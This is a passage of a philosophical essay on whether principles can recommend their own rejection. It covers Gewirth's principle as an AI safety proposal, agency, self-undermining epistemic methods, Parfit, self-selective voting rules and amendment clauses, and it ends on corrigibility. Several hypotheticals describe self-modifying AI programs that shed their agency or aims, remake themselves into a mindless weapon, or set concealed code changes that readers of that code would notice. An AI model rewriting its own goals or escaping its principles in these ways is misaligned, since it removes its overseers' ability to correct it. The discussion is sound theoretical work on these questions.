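Nearly a decade later, in *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) argued that training an AI system to share human values may protect us only temporarily. They wrote that those values may fade as the system develops, but that its rationality can only increase, because more rational systems would otherwise have an evolutionary advantage over it. They regarded Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof as the formalisation Kornai had asked for, but described much of their own proposal as a research plan. For now, they wanted to experiment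 with systems that could act only by proving theorems.

Competition may not work as reliably as this suggests. Tětek and colleagues showed that a nearly perfect agent can approve rewrites that eventually ruin it, and a system with no strong competitors might decline for a long time before anything replaced it. The comparison with geometry is also limited, because a machine can violate Gewirth's principle whenever it has the physical means, whereas it can't square the circle whatever it believes. Even if the argument is sound, a machine that violates the principle is only inconsistent.

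Kornai raised three difficulties that would remain even if Gewirth's argument were flawless.

One question is whether a machine would recognise humans as agents. People use earthworms as bait without worrying about their freedom, and they have often denied other people's rights by calling them subhuman. A much more intelligent system might regard us similarly. Kornai suggested that people could set a better example, that designers could build the ability to recognise agents deeply into the system, or that someone might prove that any agent ought to have this ability. In later slides, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) proposed that agents identify themselves by declaring that they can set their own goals, and that they submit to Gewirth's principle by doing so. But a recording could make the same declaration, so the listener would still have to decide whether to believe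 it. The formal proof does not help, because its first added premise is that agents recognise one another.

Another difficulty is that a contradiction may do an agent little harm. Kornai cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined someone accepting the label "irrational" and happily keeping his old beliefs. People often eat cheesecake while thinking they shouldn't. A contradiction would be ruinous for an agent that acts only on proofs, because the agent could then prove that any act was safe. But designers can build systems that keep working when their data are inconsistent, and such a system could ignore Gewirth's argument without becoming less capable.

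Kornai hoped that stronger agents would restrain those that ignored the principle. To support this, Kornai wanted a further theorem showing that any system of logic that can prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument also proves that argument. Agents that rejected the principle would then have to accept a weaker logic and might lose to those that kept it. Kornai called the idea speculative, and nobody in this debate has supplied such a theorem. Even with one, an agent could prove the principle and still not follow it.

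The last difficulty is the reliability of the logic. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the error in it for 11 years. From three such cases in at most three million papers, Kornai estimated at least one error per million papers in mathematics and physics, a rate far higher than one in 10⁶⁴. Kornai therefore preferred short proofs that a computer could check. Checking a proof in Isabelle makes a mistaken inference very unlikely, but it doesn't establish whether to accept the premise about necessary goods. A self-modifying agent that relied on the proof still could not prove, within its own logic, that this logic was sound.

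### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard gives another reason why a rational being might be unable to reject certain principles. In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, and her later book *Self-Constitution*, she tries to ground the authority of moral principles in what it is to be an agent. Some rules are constitutive of an activity, meaning that nobody can take part in it without being subject to them. Someone who moves a rook diagonally whenever he likes is not playing chess. For Korsgaard, to act is to make oneself into a single agent, the author of what one does, and this requires principles that unify one's conflicting impulses. She argues that moral principles are among them. If so, asking why an agent should follow moral principles is like asking why a chess player should not move a rook diagonally.

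The philosopher David Enoch replied that even if nobody can be an agent without aiming at self-constitution, this doesn't explain why one should be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aims that Korsgaard says agents must have. If someone tells the shmagent that its movements don't count as actions, it can reply that it is happy with shmactions. Similarly, someone who would rather play "shmess" has no reason to obey a rule just because it is essential to chess.

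The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. A chess player can stop and ask whether to go on playing, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already looking for reasons and preparing to act on them. The shmagent therefore cannot ask its question from outside agency. Some philosophers add that agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

The reply shows that a person who asks for reasons has not escaped agency, but it is less clear that this gives the aims of agency any authority. A prisoner forced to play chess every day cannot escape the game, but he may still have no reason to want to win.

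Agency is not inescapable in the same way for a being that can modify itself. Suppose the reservoir program could install a mechanical float valve that would always open the gates at the right moment, and then delete itself. The valve would make no choices. The program would be an agent while it considered this plan, so any principles constitutive of agency would apply to its decision. But they would not obviously require it to remain an agent, since the rules of an activity can permit quitting it, as the rules of chess permit a player to resign.

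Gewirth's argument would not necessarily keep the program an agent either. The program needs freedom and well-being only as long as achieving its purpose depends on what it does. Once the valve works, the purpose no longer depends on the program, so it no longer needs either.

If Gewirth is right, the program would still have to respect other agents when it made the change. Kornai points out that an agent cannot escape responsibility for harm by creating an instrument to do it. A machine that turned itself into a mindless weapon would therefore violate the principle when it rewrote itself. Afterwards the principle would no longer apply to it, and nothing in the weapon would detect a contradiction.

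A more worrying case is a machine that stops being an agent in the philosopher's sense but remains just as capable. Whether this is possible depends on what agency requires. If any system that pursues goals is an agent, no machine could give up agency and still plan effectively. But a paperclip maximiser is an agent by this definition, and it is hard to see how respect for others follows from wanting paperclips. If agency also requires a system to unify itself under principles, or to claim rights, a morality may follow more easily, but a machine could then remove those features and still plan effectively.

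Under Kornai's standard for free choice, any machine with nondeterministic computation, in which more than one next step is possible, has the essential features of Gewirth's agency. If agency also required nondeterminism, a machine could stop being an agent by fixing each of its choices in advance, perhaps without becoming any worse at achieving its earlier goals.

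## Is a principle refuted if it recommends its own rejection?

Some principles recommend or permit their own removal. An agent that follows causal decision theory would prefer a successor with a different theory, and Kant's formula lets an agent abandon the formula to save a million lives. Whether this refutes a principle seems to depend on what the principle is for. Many philosophers who study belief think that a method of forming beliefs cannot coherently recommend a rival, but Parfit argued that a theory about how to act can recommend a rival and still be true.

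### Methods that recommend a rival

An inductive method is a rule for deciding what to believe on the basis of experience. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a family of such methods. Suppose someone draws balls from a bag of red and black balls, putting each one back, and has drawn r red balls in n draws. Each of Carnap's methods estimates the chance that the next ball will be red as

(r + λ/2) / (n + λ),

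where λ is a number that determines how slowly the method responds to evidence. After 8 red balls in 10 draws, the method with λ = 0 gives 0.8, and the method with λ = 10 gives 0.65.

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis pointed out that people can use an inductive method to estimate how accurate inductive methods will be, including that method itself. He compared inductive methods to a consumer magazine that also rates consumer magazines. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He thought it unreasonable to adopt a method that isn't immodest, because anyone who trusted it would have to trust its estimate that a rival was better.

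Immodesty is not enough to make a method reasonable. Under Lewis's assumptions, exactly one of Carnap's methods was immodest, but sometimes it was the one with λ = 0. After a single draw that produces a red ball, that method gives probability 1 to the next ball being red. Lewis concluded that he should reconsider his assumptions, including how he measured accuracy.

### Disagreement about disagreement

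Adam Elga developed Lewis's comparison in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). His target was conciliationism, the view that people should become less confident of a claim when they learn that an epistemic peer rejects it. An epistemic peer has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. In a standard example, you and some friends split a restaurant bill evenly. You calculate that each share is $43, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Most philosophers agree that you should become less sure of your answer.

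Suppose your credence, or degree of confidence, that the share is $43 was 0.9, and your friend's was 0.1. If you give both opinions equal weight, your credence falls to 0.5. You then meet a philosopher whom you consider a peer, and who is as confident that you should have stayed at 0.9 as you are that you should have conciliated. Conciliationism applies to this disagreement too, so you become evenly divided between the two views. It now seems natural to average the credences they recommend:

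½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7.

But conciliationism still recommends a credence of 0.5 for the bill. It therefore supports 0.5 directly and 0.7 indirectly, by requiring you to doubt conciliationism itself, and you cannot have both credences.

Elga compares conciliationism to an imaginary issue of *Consumer Reports* that recommends buying only toaster X, but also recommends following a rival magazine that recommends buying only toaster Y. He concludes that conciliationism is incoherent and that there is "no good reply" to this objection. The argument applies even if every philosopher accepts conciliationism, because the view would still give conflicting advice for the possible case in which peers reject it.

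Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, showed that Elga's argument needs a further premise, which Christensen calls level-connection, that your confidence in a claim should fit your beliefs about how confident it is rational to be. Without this premise, you could become less confident of conciliationism and still leave your credence about the bill at 0.5. But a conciliationist cannot easily give up level-connection. Your friend's answer matters because it suggests that you made a mistake, and if such evidence had no bearing on your answer, you would have no reason to conciliate about the bill.

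Averaging also gives strange results when the disputed claim is conciliationism itself. Christensen imagines Connie, whose credence in conciliationism is 0.99 until she meets an equally confident opponent and drops to about 0.5. She now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 0.99, so she averages the two and rises to about 0.75. But this makes conciliationism look more likely again, so she should fall to about 0.62, and so on. The philosopher Matt Weiner showed that these adjustments can settle. If Connie had started out certain, her final credence c would satisfy

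c = c × ½ + (1 − c) × 1,

which gives c = 2/3. But the more weight Connie gives to conciliationism, the lower the credence in conciliationism that the average produces. Christensen blames the averaging rule for this oddity. Elga's argument survives without that rule, since it needs only the weaker idea that people who doubt a rule should rely on it less.

### An exemption for the view itself

Elga's remedy was to make conciliationism partial. People should conciliate about restaurant bills, the weather and most other things, but not about the right way to respond to disagreement.

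This looks arbitrary, since questions about disagreement are hardly easier than questions about the weather. Elga responds by imagining a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* is rigorous about toasters and cars but has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. The editors can reply that they present their recommendations as good ones, and that it would be inconsistent to rate contrary recommendations more highly. Elga argues that the same constraint applies to any fundamental method, meaning one that no other method governs. If so, the exemption follows from the need to give consistent advice.

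Christensen accepted that this makes the exemption less arbitrary but still found it hard to believe. People reach the partial view through the same kind of difficult philosophical reasoning that they use on other topics. If many equally able philosophers reject it, those who remain certain of it must think they are unusually reliable on this one topic, or unusually lucky. Consistency doesn't favour the partial view either, as Elga recognised, because a completely stubborn view, on which disagreement never matters, is consistent without any exemption.

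### Ideals that conflict

Christensen also thought that Elga's argument would refute too much. Suppose you think about a complicated question for ten minutes and reach an answer. You then learn that many people, most of them cleverer than you, have thought about it at length and independently reached the opposite answer. You should surely become less confident. The principle that requires this could apply to itself, because such people might all reject it. Elga's argument would therefore make it incoherent too. The argument would also threaten a rule that doctors should trust a diagnosis less when they learn that they made it while exhausted and drugged.

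Christensen therefore proposed that self-undermining reveals a conflict between two sound ideals, level-connection and taking evidence of your own mistakes seriously. In the bill example, staying at 0.5 violates level-connection, while moving to 0.7 gives too little weight to the evidence that you made a mistake.

Similar conflicts arise even when no principle applies to itself. Suppose a woman proves a theorem correctly and then learns that someone had given her a drug that makes people reason badly. Logic supports certainty in the theorem, and the news about the drug supports doubt. Whatever credence she chooses, she will fall short of at least one of these ideals, but this does not show that either is mistaken.

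Christensen acknowledged that this reply has a drawback, because if ideals can conflict, there may be no simple formula for what to believe. The reply defends conciliationism against the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't settle whether your credence about the bill should be 0.5, 0.7 or something in between.

In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* (2020), Christensen instead questions level-connection itself. A belief is akratic if the person who holds it thinks it is irrational. Christensen imagines a student, Dara, whose professors all teach that only deductive proof makes a belief rational, although they accept that past experience is a good guide to the truth. They are wrong about rationality, but Dara has good reason to trust them. Dara also believes from experience that his sandwich will nourish rather than poison him. It would be foolish to give up this belief merely because it counts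 as irrational under his professors' theory. Similarly, a conciliationist who comes to doubt conciliationism might reasonably go on conciliating.

Lewis's test does not rule this out because, as Christensen (2026) notes in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, it requires only that a method be accurate by its own estimate, not that it also be rational. Dara expects his belief to be accurate, but Christensen now rejects this as a general explanation of why such beliefs are reasonable. People can have good reason to accept a misleading theory of accuracy too.

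For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone might measure inaccuracy by the distance between a credence in heads and the truth, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. A credence of 0.6 then has an expected inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while certainty of heads has only 0.4. (A more popular measure squares the distances, which gives 0.24 and 0.4, and so favours 0.6.) Even a person who accepts the first measure should be 60 per cent confident of heads. A credence can therefore be reasonable even if no belief about its accuracy supports it.

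Christensen concludes that discovering a belief is irrational usually calls for changing it only because the discovery reveals something else. If a pilot learns that a calculation was irrational because the cabin was short of oxygen, the lack of oxygen is a reason to doubt the answer, whereas Dara has learned nothing comparable about his sandwich.

### Can conciliationists defend their view?

Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argued that conciliationists will almost certainly never be justified in believing their own view. Any defence of it needs premises that philosophical peers will almost certainly dispute, and conciliationists must then suspend judgement about the defence. Dixon applied this argument to Elga's exemption, which Christensen and others have rejected, and to Will Fleisher's proposal that researchers may "endorse" a theory, pursuing and defending it without believing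 it. Other philosophers disagree about whether endorsement is the right attitude. Dixon accepts that none of this shows conciliationism is false, but thinks people should abandon a view that they can almost certainly never justifiably believe.

Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, replied that the argument is weaker if people adjust their credences instead of suspending judgement. If nine peers have a credence of 0.9 in conciliationism and one has 0.1, their average is 0.82, which may be high enough for belief.

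This shows that a few dissenters need not undermine the view, but whether it undermines itself then depends on how many people happen to accept it. Christensen estimated in 2009 that philosophers were about evenly divided, and an even split between 0.9 and 0.1 averages only 0.5. Justin's reply also doesn't answer Elga's argument, which requires only a possible case in which enough peers dissent. Christensen told 3:16 AM, an online interview magazine, that he was probably a bit more confident in conciliationism than the view allows.

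Gausselin's *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* presents a related problem that would remain even if conciliationism were exempt from itself. Tom disagrees with Jimmy about a philosophical question and conciliates because he regards Jimmy as a peer. The next day, Jimmy says that he is not Tom's intellectual equal and that Tom should ignore his opinions. If Tom's credence that Jimmy is a peer is 0.9 and Jimmy's is 0.1, giving both equal weight lowers Tom's to 0.5. Because Tom respects Jimmy's judgement, he now has reason to stop respecting it and return to his original answer. Elga's exemption cannot help, because Jimmy's ability is an ordinary fact, and Tom should remain open to evidence about it.

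The philosopher Aleks Knoks replies that a similar puzzle arises whenever a trusted witness claims something that implies he is unreliable. Gausselin thinks this reply misses the deeper problem, which is that Tom receives incompatible advice about the original question. But if anyone who relies on testimony can receive incompatible advice, that is not a reason to reject conciliationism in particular.

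### Theories that people may do better not to believe

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well as a result. The Self-interest Theory can be self-defeating in this way. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. By the theory's standards, working this hard is irrational. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring, which would be worse for her overall. The theory therefore recommends that she keep a desire that will sometimes make her act irrationally.

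Another of Parfit's examples draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had studied how people can gain by being unable to respond to threats. An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. The police are 15 minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He then begs the robber to kill the children he loves. When the robber tortures him, he complains of the agony and asks for more. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has little to gain by staying.

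The man might hurt himself or his children before the drug wears off, but this risk is much smaller than the one he has escaped. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Begging a robber to kill one's children is still irrational under the drug, but taking the drug was rational because of how the robber would respond.

Parfit made a similar point about consequentialism. In his example, Clare can either benefit her own child or give a much greater benefit to a stranger, and she benefits her child out of love. Her act is wrong by consequentialist standards. But the world would probably be worse if parents did not love their children this strongly, and parents who do will sometimes favour them. It would therefore be wrong for Clare to rid herself of this love, which is why Parfit called her act blameless wrongdoing.

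Clare could continue to believe in consequentialism. But suppose that consequentialists too often persuaded themselves that lying or killing was for the best. If outcomes would be better when people believed that such acts were simply wrong, consequentialism would be self-effacing, like the Self-interest Theory in the world of lie detectors.

Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it recommends its own rejection, and he denied that this makes the theory false. He imagined that Satan ruled the universe. Satan could not change which theory was true, but he could make belief in the true theory have bad effects by that theory's own standards. Any theory on which effects matter would then recommend that people stop believing it. Since Satan could do this to whichever theory was true, being self-effacing cannot show that a theory is false.

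Some theories do fail in their own terms, however. Suppose two parents each have a child in danger of both a minor injury and a serious one. Each parent can prevent either the minor injury to their own child or the serious injury to the other's. If both put their own child first, as common-sense morality tells them to, both children suffer the serious injury. Parfit called such a rule directly self-defeating, because the harm comes from everyone successfully following it. He thought this was a good reason to revise common-sense morality, which is meant as a code for people to follow together. He did not think a Prisoner's Dilemma refutes the Self-interest Theory in the same way, because that theory is meant to guide each person separately, and each does better by following it whatever the other does.

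### Must people be able to accept a moral theory openly?

A self-effacing morality can seem objectionable even if it is consistent. John Rawls held that principles of justice must meet a publicity condition, meaning that people can accept them openly and know that others accept them too. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, had allowed that an enlightened few might rightly follow a doctrine they kept secret from everyone else. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", comparing the few to colonial officials who ruled by principles they did not disclose to the people they governed.

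Parfit replied that the force of the objection depends on what morality is. If a society makes its morality to regulate how its members treat one another, a theory that they could not openly accept would be unsuitable. But if a moral theory can simply be true, it may not be good for people to believe or announce it.

A consequentialist can accept many of the objections to secrecy, since rulers who deceive people usually abuse their power, and people who discover the deception lose trust. These are reasons to publish the theory in most circumstances, but not all. Someone who objects to secrecy even when it does no harm must defend the publicity condition on other grounds. The condition also has less force against the Self-interest Theory, because a theory of what is rational for one person is not meant to be a shared code.

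### Recommending a rival because it is right, or because it is useful

*Consumer Reports* would contradict itself if it recommended only toaster X and also told readers that a rival magazine was right to recommend toaster Y. But suppose a millionaire pays $10,000 to everyone who follows the rival's advice. *Consumer Reports* could then, without contradicting itself, rate X the better toaster and advise readers to buy Y for the money.

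The theories Parfit discussed recommend their rivals for the second kind of reason. Under the Self-interest Theory, a belief can make a person's life go better or worse, like a job or a drug. The theory can therefore separate what makes an act rational from what people should believe about rational acts. Conciliationism, however, concerns only what people should believe in response to evidence. It recommends accepting a rival only when the evidence suggests that the rival is correct, and someone who thinks a method is correct seems committed to using it.

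The contrast is not perfect. Clare cannot do everything that consequentialism recommends, because her love will sometimes lead her to favour her child. But consequentialism can rank her possible lives by their outcomes, and a life that includes both the love and a few wrong acts may rank highest. Christensen's conflicting ideals provide no such common measure. Christensen's later work separates what it is rational to believe from what a person thinks it is rational to believe. If that separation is sound, a method of forming beliefs can also survive recommending doubts about itself.

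### When an agent can delete its theory

A program that can modify itself can carry out either kind of recommendation. In Elga's abstract version of the argument, a method recommends one belief after someone sees lightning and then a rainbow. But it also recommends switching, after the lightning, to a second method that recommends a different belief after the rainbow. A program that rewrites itself at the lightning will not face conflicting recommendations at the rainbow, because by then it runs only the second method. We can describe the whole program as following one consistent rule: use the first method until there is lightning, and then the second. Elga's constraint then applies to this larger rule.

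Self-effacement becomes practical for a theory of action when an agent can easily rewrite itself. Parfit's promise-keepers needed hypnotists, whereas a program could delete its own theory. Suppose a program runs a relief fund and aims at the best overall results. Donors can read its code, and they will give far more to a program that keeps its promises even when breaking one would do more good. The program therefore replaces its aim with a fixed set of rules that includes keeping promises. The fund saves more lives, as the program intended, but the program no longer has the aim that led it to make the change.

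This could become dangerous if circumstances changed. If a flood made keeping a promise disastrous, the original program would have reason to revise the rules, but its successor would not. The drug in Parfit's robbery wears off, and the program could try to copy this by storing its old code and setting a date to restore it. But donors who can read the code would also see the date, and might stop trusting the program's promises as the date approached. The program could instead let people correct its rules, if it would accept their corrections.

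## Can a voting rule be chosen by its own vote?

A voting rule turns several people's rankings of options into one choice. A group can also use its voting rule to decide which voting rule to have. To predict how people will vote, we need to know how they would rank the rules.

The simplest assumption is that voters care only about results. If they know how everyone ranks the options, they can work out what each rule would elect, and each voter will prefer the rule whose winner they like better. Suppose seven voters are choosing between a, b and c. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third.

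| Voters | Ranking | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c | plurality |
| 2 | b, c, a | Borda |
| 2 | c, b, a | Borda |

Plurality elects a, which has three first-place votes. Borda elects b, which has nine points against six each for a and c. If the group then uses plurality to choose between the two rules, Borda wins by four to three.

Borda can also lose its own vote. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko describe three voters and five options. The first two voters rank the options a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Borda elects b by nine points to a's eight. A dictatorship of the first voter would elect a, which the first two voters prefer to b, so the dictatorship would beat Borda in a Borda vote between the two rules.

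A "social choice function" is a voting rule that always produces a single winner. It is self-selective for a given set of rankings and rival rules if it chooses itself when the group uses it to choose between itself and the rivals. Voters are indifferent between rules that elect the same option, so the rule only has to choose itself under some way of breaking those ties. It is universally self-selective if it is self-selective for every set of rankings and every finite list of rivals.

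A voting rule can easily choose itself in a single case. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters and four options in which plurality, Borda and two other rules each elect a different option. The vote on the rules is then the same as the vote on the options, with the names changed, so each rule chooses itself.

### Why only a dictatorship always chooses itself

A voting rule is neutral if the names of the options don't affect the result, and unanimous if it elects any option that everyone ranks first. In 2000 the economist Semih Koray proved that when there can be three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favourite.

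A dictatorship passes because no rival can elect anything the dictator likes better. The harder part is to show that every other rule fails.

Suppose a universally self-selective rule elects x, and let y be any other option. Some neutral rule elects y, and every neutral rule counts as a rival. In a vote between the two rules, people rank the rules as they rank x and y. The first rule must choose itself, so it must also elect x when x and y are the only options. The same reasoning applies to votes among more than two rules, so removing losing options can never change the winner. Plurality violates this condition in the seven-voter example, where removing c makes b win by four to three.

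The condition also prevents the rule's pairwise results from forming a cycle. Suppose a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a. Whichever option won when all three were available, removing the option it beats would make it lose to the other one.

Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice provides the last step. Call a group decisive if it gets its way on any pair of options when its members agree and everyone else disagrees. If one voter disagrees with all the others, either that voter or the others must win, so some decisive group leaves somebody out. If the group has more than one member, split it into two parts and suppose people vote as follows:

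- One part ranks the options a, b, c.
- The other part ranks them b, c, a.
- Everyone outside the group ranks them c, a, b.

The whole group prefers b to c, so b beats c. If b also beats a, the second part has got its way alone. If a beats b, then a must also beat c to avoid a cycle, and only the first part wants that. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument leaves a single voter. Unanimity then ensures that this voter is a dictator.

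If unanimity is not required, one other kind of rule passes, the anti-dictatorship, which always elects the option that a particular voter likes least. That voter likes no rule less than the anti-dictatorship, so the anti-dictatorship elects itself.

### Fewer rivals or simpler preferences

Koray and Slinko observe that in the theorem, rules compete with rivals "that no society will ever contemplate using". They tried admitting only efficient rules, which never elect an option if there is another that everyone prefers. With at least three voters, the only efficient rules that choose themselves are dictatorship and "Pareto anti-dictatorship", which elects the efficient option that a particular voter likes least. Koray and Slinko point out that the anti-dictatorship's outcome depends on everyone's opinions and gives nobody an unfair advantage. But the rule gives one voter an unfair disadvantage,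 so few groups would want it.

Restricting voters' preferences helps more. Suppose a committee is setting the office thermostat, and each member likes a temperature less the further it is above or below their favourite. *Constitutionally consistent voting rules over single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya, 2019) shows that, with preferences like these, some rules that treat all voters alike are selected when they are used to choose among rules. These include the rules that pick the median, lowest or highest favourite. For example, the member who wants the coldest office prefers the rule that picks the lowest favourite temperature. If the committee orders the rules by the temperatures they produce and picks the lowest of the members' favourite rules, it gets that same rule.

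Referendums on voting rules usually offer only two choices. In 1993, for instance, 53.6 per cent of New Zealand's voters chose to replace first-past-the-post with a proportional system. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) shows that Koray's theorem still holds when a rule has to beat its rivals only one at a time, because any neutral rule that can do this is also universally self-selective.

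The same paper finds an exception when some option always beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. If voting rules have to handle only such cases, electing that option is the only neutral and unanimous rule that treats voters alike and chooses itself. It chooses itself because most voters prefer its winner to any other option a rival rule might elect. Any other rule of this kind sometimes elects a different option. Most voters then prefer the rule that elects the majority winner, and since the rule in use must follow the majority in a vote between two rules, it chooses that rival.

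### How large a majority to require

People usually choose a voting rule before they know what they will be voting on. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) models groups in this position. On each future issue, the group will either keep the status quo or make a change, and a change needs at least s votes. Each voter has a fixed probability of favouring a change, independently of the others, and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. A threshold s is self-stable if no other threshold has s or more voters who prefer it to s.

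This test is easier to pass than Koray's, because a rule only has to avoid being replaced. Under a unanimity rule, a single voter who is content with the rule can keep it in place. Barbera and Jackson also compare a threshold only with other thresholds, all of which give voters equal power.

If an odd number of voters all have the same probability of favouring change, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even if each voter is 99 per cent likely to oppose any given change. To see why, suppose that three out of five such voters turn out to favour some change. Each voter has a three in five chance of being one of them, so each would want the three to win.

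When voters differ, there may be no self-stable threshold. In Barbera and Jackson's example, three of the five voters favour a change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. Their preferred thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

- Everyone would raise a threshold of 1 and lower a threshold of 5.
- At 4, the first four voters have enough votes to lower it to 3.
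- At 3, the first three have enough votes to lower it to 2.
- At 2, the last two have enough votes to raise it back to 3.

The first three voters prefer a threshold of 2 to a threshold of 3 by a tiny margin, and only because each of them has about a 50.3 per cent chance of being in favour of a change when exactly two people are. This slight preference is enough to keep the group from settling on a threshold.

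The group can keep its voting rule stable by setting a separate threshold for changing it. Suppose ordinary changes need three votes and changes to that requirement need four. If only three people want to lower the requirement and only one wants to raise it, neither side has enough votes and it stays. Barbera and Jackson proved that simple majority rule for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. Simple majority satisfies the larger side on every issue, so no other threshold could make everybody better off, and at least one person will block any change.

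Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the voting rule does not always keep simple majority rule in place. In another of their examples, 11 of 16 voters are each 99 per cent likely to favour a change to the status quo, and the other five are each 1 per cent likely to. The 11 would like to lower the threshold for such changes below a simple majority, and they make up more than two-thirds of the group, which is enough to pass the new rule.

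The higher threshold also fails if people can get around it. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds majority, but voters could change this requirement by a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote. Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) adds that control over budgets, appointments and emergencies may let an ordinary majority make a higher rule ineffective without repealing it.

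Gafni also allowed voters to propose rules that give some people more power than others. Suppose three people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any change, independently of the others. Each is on the winning side three-quarters of the time, losing only when the other two both vote the other way. Two of them then propose that a change should pass only if both of them vote for it, however the third person votes. Each of the two would still win three-quarters of the time, while the third would win only half the time. The proposal would leave the two no worse off, so they might vote for it.

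Gafni proved that if indifferent voters may vote either way, dictatorship is the only rule certain to survive under these beliefs. The result covers every rule under which extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous group gets its way. It assumes that voters consider only the next rule and not what might replace it later. Voters who foresaw that a series of changes would lead to dictatorship might reject the first one.

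### Can an amendment clause amend itself?

A constitution's amendment clause is often the only authority for changing that clause. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that such a change is logically impossible. The philosopher Peter Suber sets out the argument in a chapter of a book on the problem. Suber, in *Self-Application*, treats an amendment as an inference, which might go like this:

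1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified a new clause, which requires only two-thirds.
3. So the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the states ratify it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, since the two give different results for an amendment that 70 per cent of the states ratify. A valid inference from consistent premises cannot have a conclusion that contradicts one of them. Ross concluded that the old clause cannot make the new one valid.

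One reply is that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Ross answered that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so any justification of the new clause must still use the old one as a premise. He is right about deduction, where a conclusion loses its support if we withdraw a premise. But legal acts often outlast the rules that authorised them, as when a couple stays married after a new law replaces the one they married under.

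Ross thought that amendment clauses change under an unwritten higher rule that authorises their replacement. Suber (1990) points out in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* that nobody could then change the higher rule, because it could not authorise its own amendment and there would be no rule above it to do so.

Ross also argued that a clause cannot meaningfully refer to itself. If we replace the words "this sentence" in "this sentence is false" with the sentence they refer to, we get another sentence containing the same words, and so on for ever. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause can refer to itself as well as to other things. "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has a clear meaning because the section contains other provisions. Suber thinks Hart was plainly right and that Ross had to weaken the ban on self-reference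 in response.

Hart also distinguished two kinds of unlimited legal power. A parliament with continuing power can make any law at any time, except one that permanently limits its own power, while a parliament with self-embracing power can impose such a limit and is then bound by it. British lawyers have faced the question of which kind of power Parliament has in disputes over whether the House of Lords could validly agree to its own abolition.

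The distinction clarifies what a parliament or an amendment clause might do, but Suber denies that it removes Ross's contradiction. A rule can authorise people to adopt another rule that is inconsistent with it, but the two rules will still be inconsistent.

Suber accepts the contradiction and rejects the idea that legal change has to be a valid inference. Building on Hart, he argues that a rule is law because the people and officials of a society accept it as law. Forty-seven of the 50 American states have used their amendment clauses to change those same clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes. This is strong evidence that self-amendment is lawful. Suber's view also explains why a clause that declares itself unchangeable may not last, since a later generation can stop accepting the declaration.

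### From many voters to one agent

Koray's theorem concerns rules that combine several people's preferences, so it does not show that a single agent's principles will recommend their own replacement. An agent with one ranking of outcomes is in the position of a dictator. If its rule is to choose whatever it ranks highest, and it judges rules only by what they choose, no other rule can do better. Causal decision theory and satisficing do recommend their own replacement, but for reasons unrelated to combining preferences.

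The theorem could matter to an agent whose choices come from several conflicting rankings. Suppose someone is unsure which of several moral theories is right and decides what to do by a vote among them. If the voting rule is also put to a vote, it may lose to another rule. It could always choose itself if one theory had the final say, but the person may have held a vote to avoid giving any theory that power. Like the theories Parfit defended, a rule that sometimes selects a different rule may still be the right one to use.

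Whether a rule chooses itself depends on the alternatives considered, for a single agent as well as for a group of voters. Simple majority is stable among equal voters who consider only other thresholds, but it may not survive once they can propose unequal rules. Similarly, whether a decision theory recommends itself depends on which worlds we ask it to handle.

Ross's puzzle applies less well to a program that rewrites its own code. The new rule does not need to derive its authority from the old one, because the computer will run the new code either way.

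A separate amendment threshold would also protect a single agent less than it protects a group, where people who would lose from a change can block it. An agent could prevent some mistakes by requiring stronger evidence to change its principles than to act on them. But if a change is clearly better by all the standards the agent now holds, it has no reason to block the change.

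## Can a principle of accepting correction keep itself in place?

An agent that judges every change by its own standards tends to keep any mistakes in those standards. Its designers could instead give other people the power to change it. An agent is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction, change or shutdown by the people responsible for it. A corrigible agent should let those people change anything about it, including its corrigibility, but it should not remove its corrigibility on its own initiative or build a successor that lacks it.

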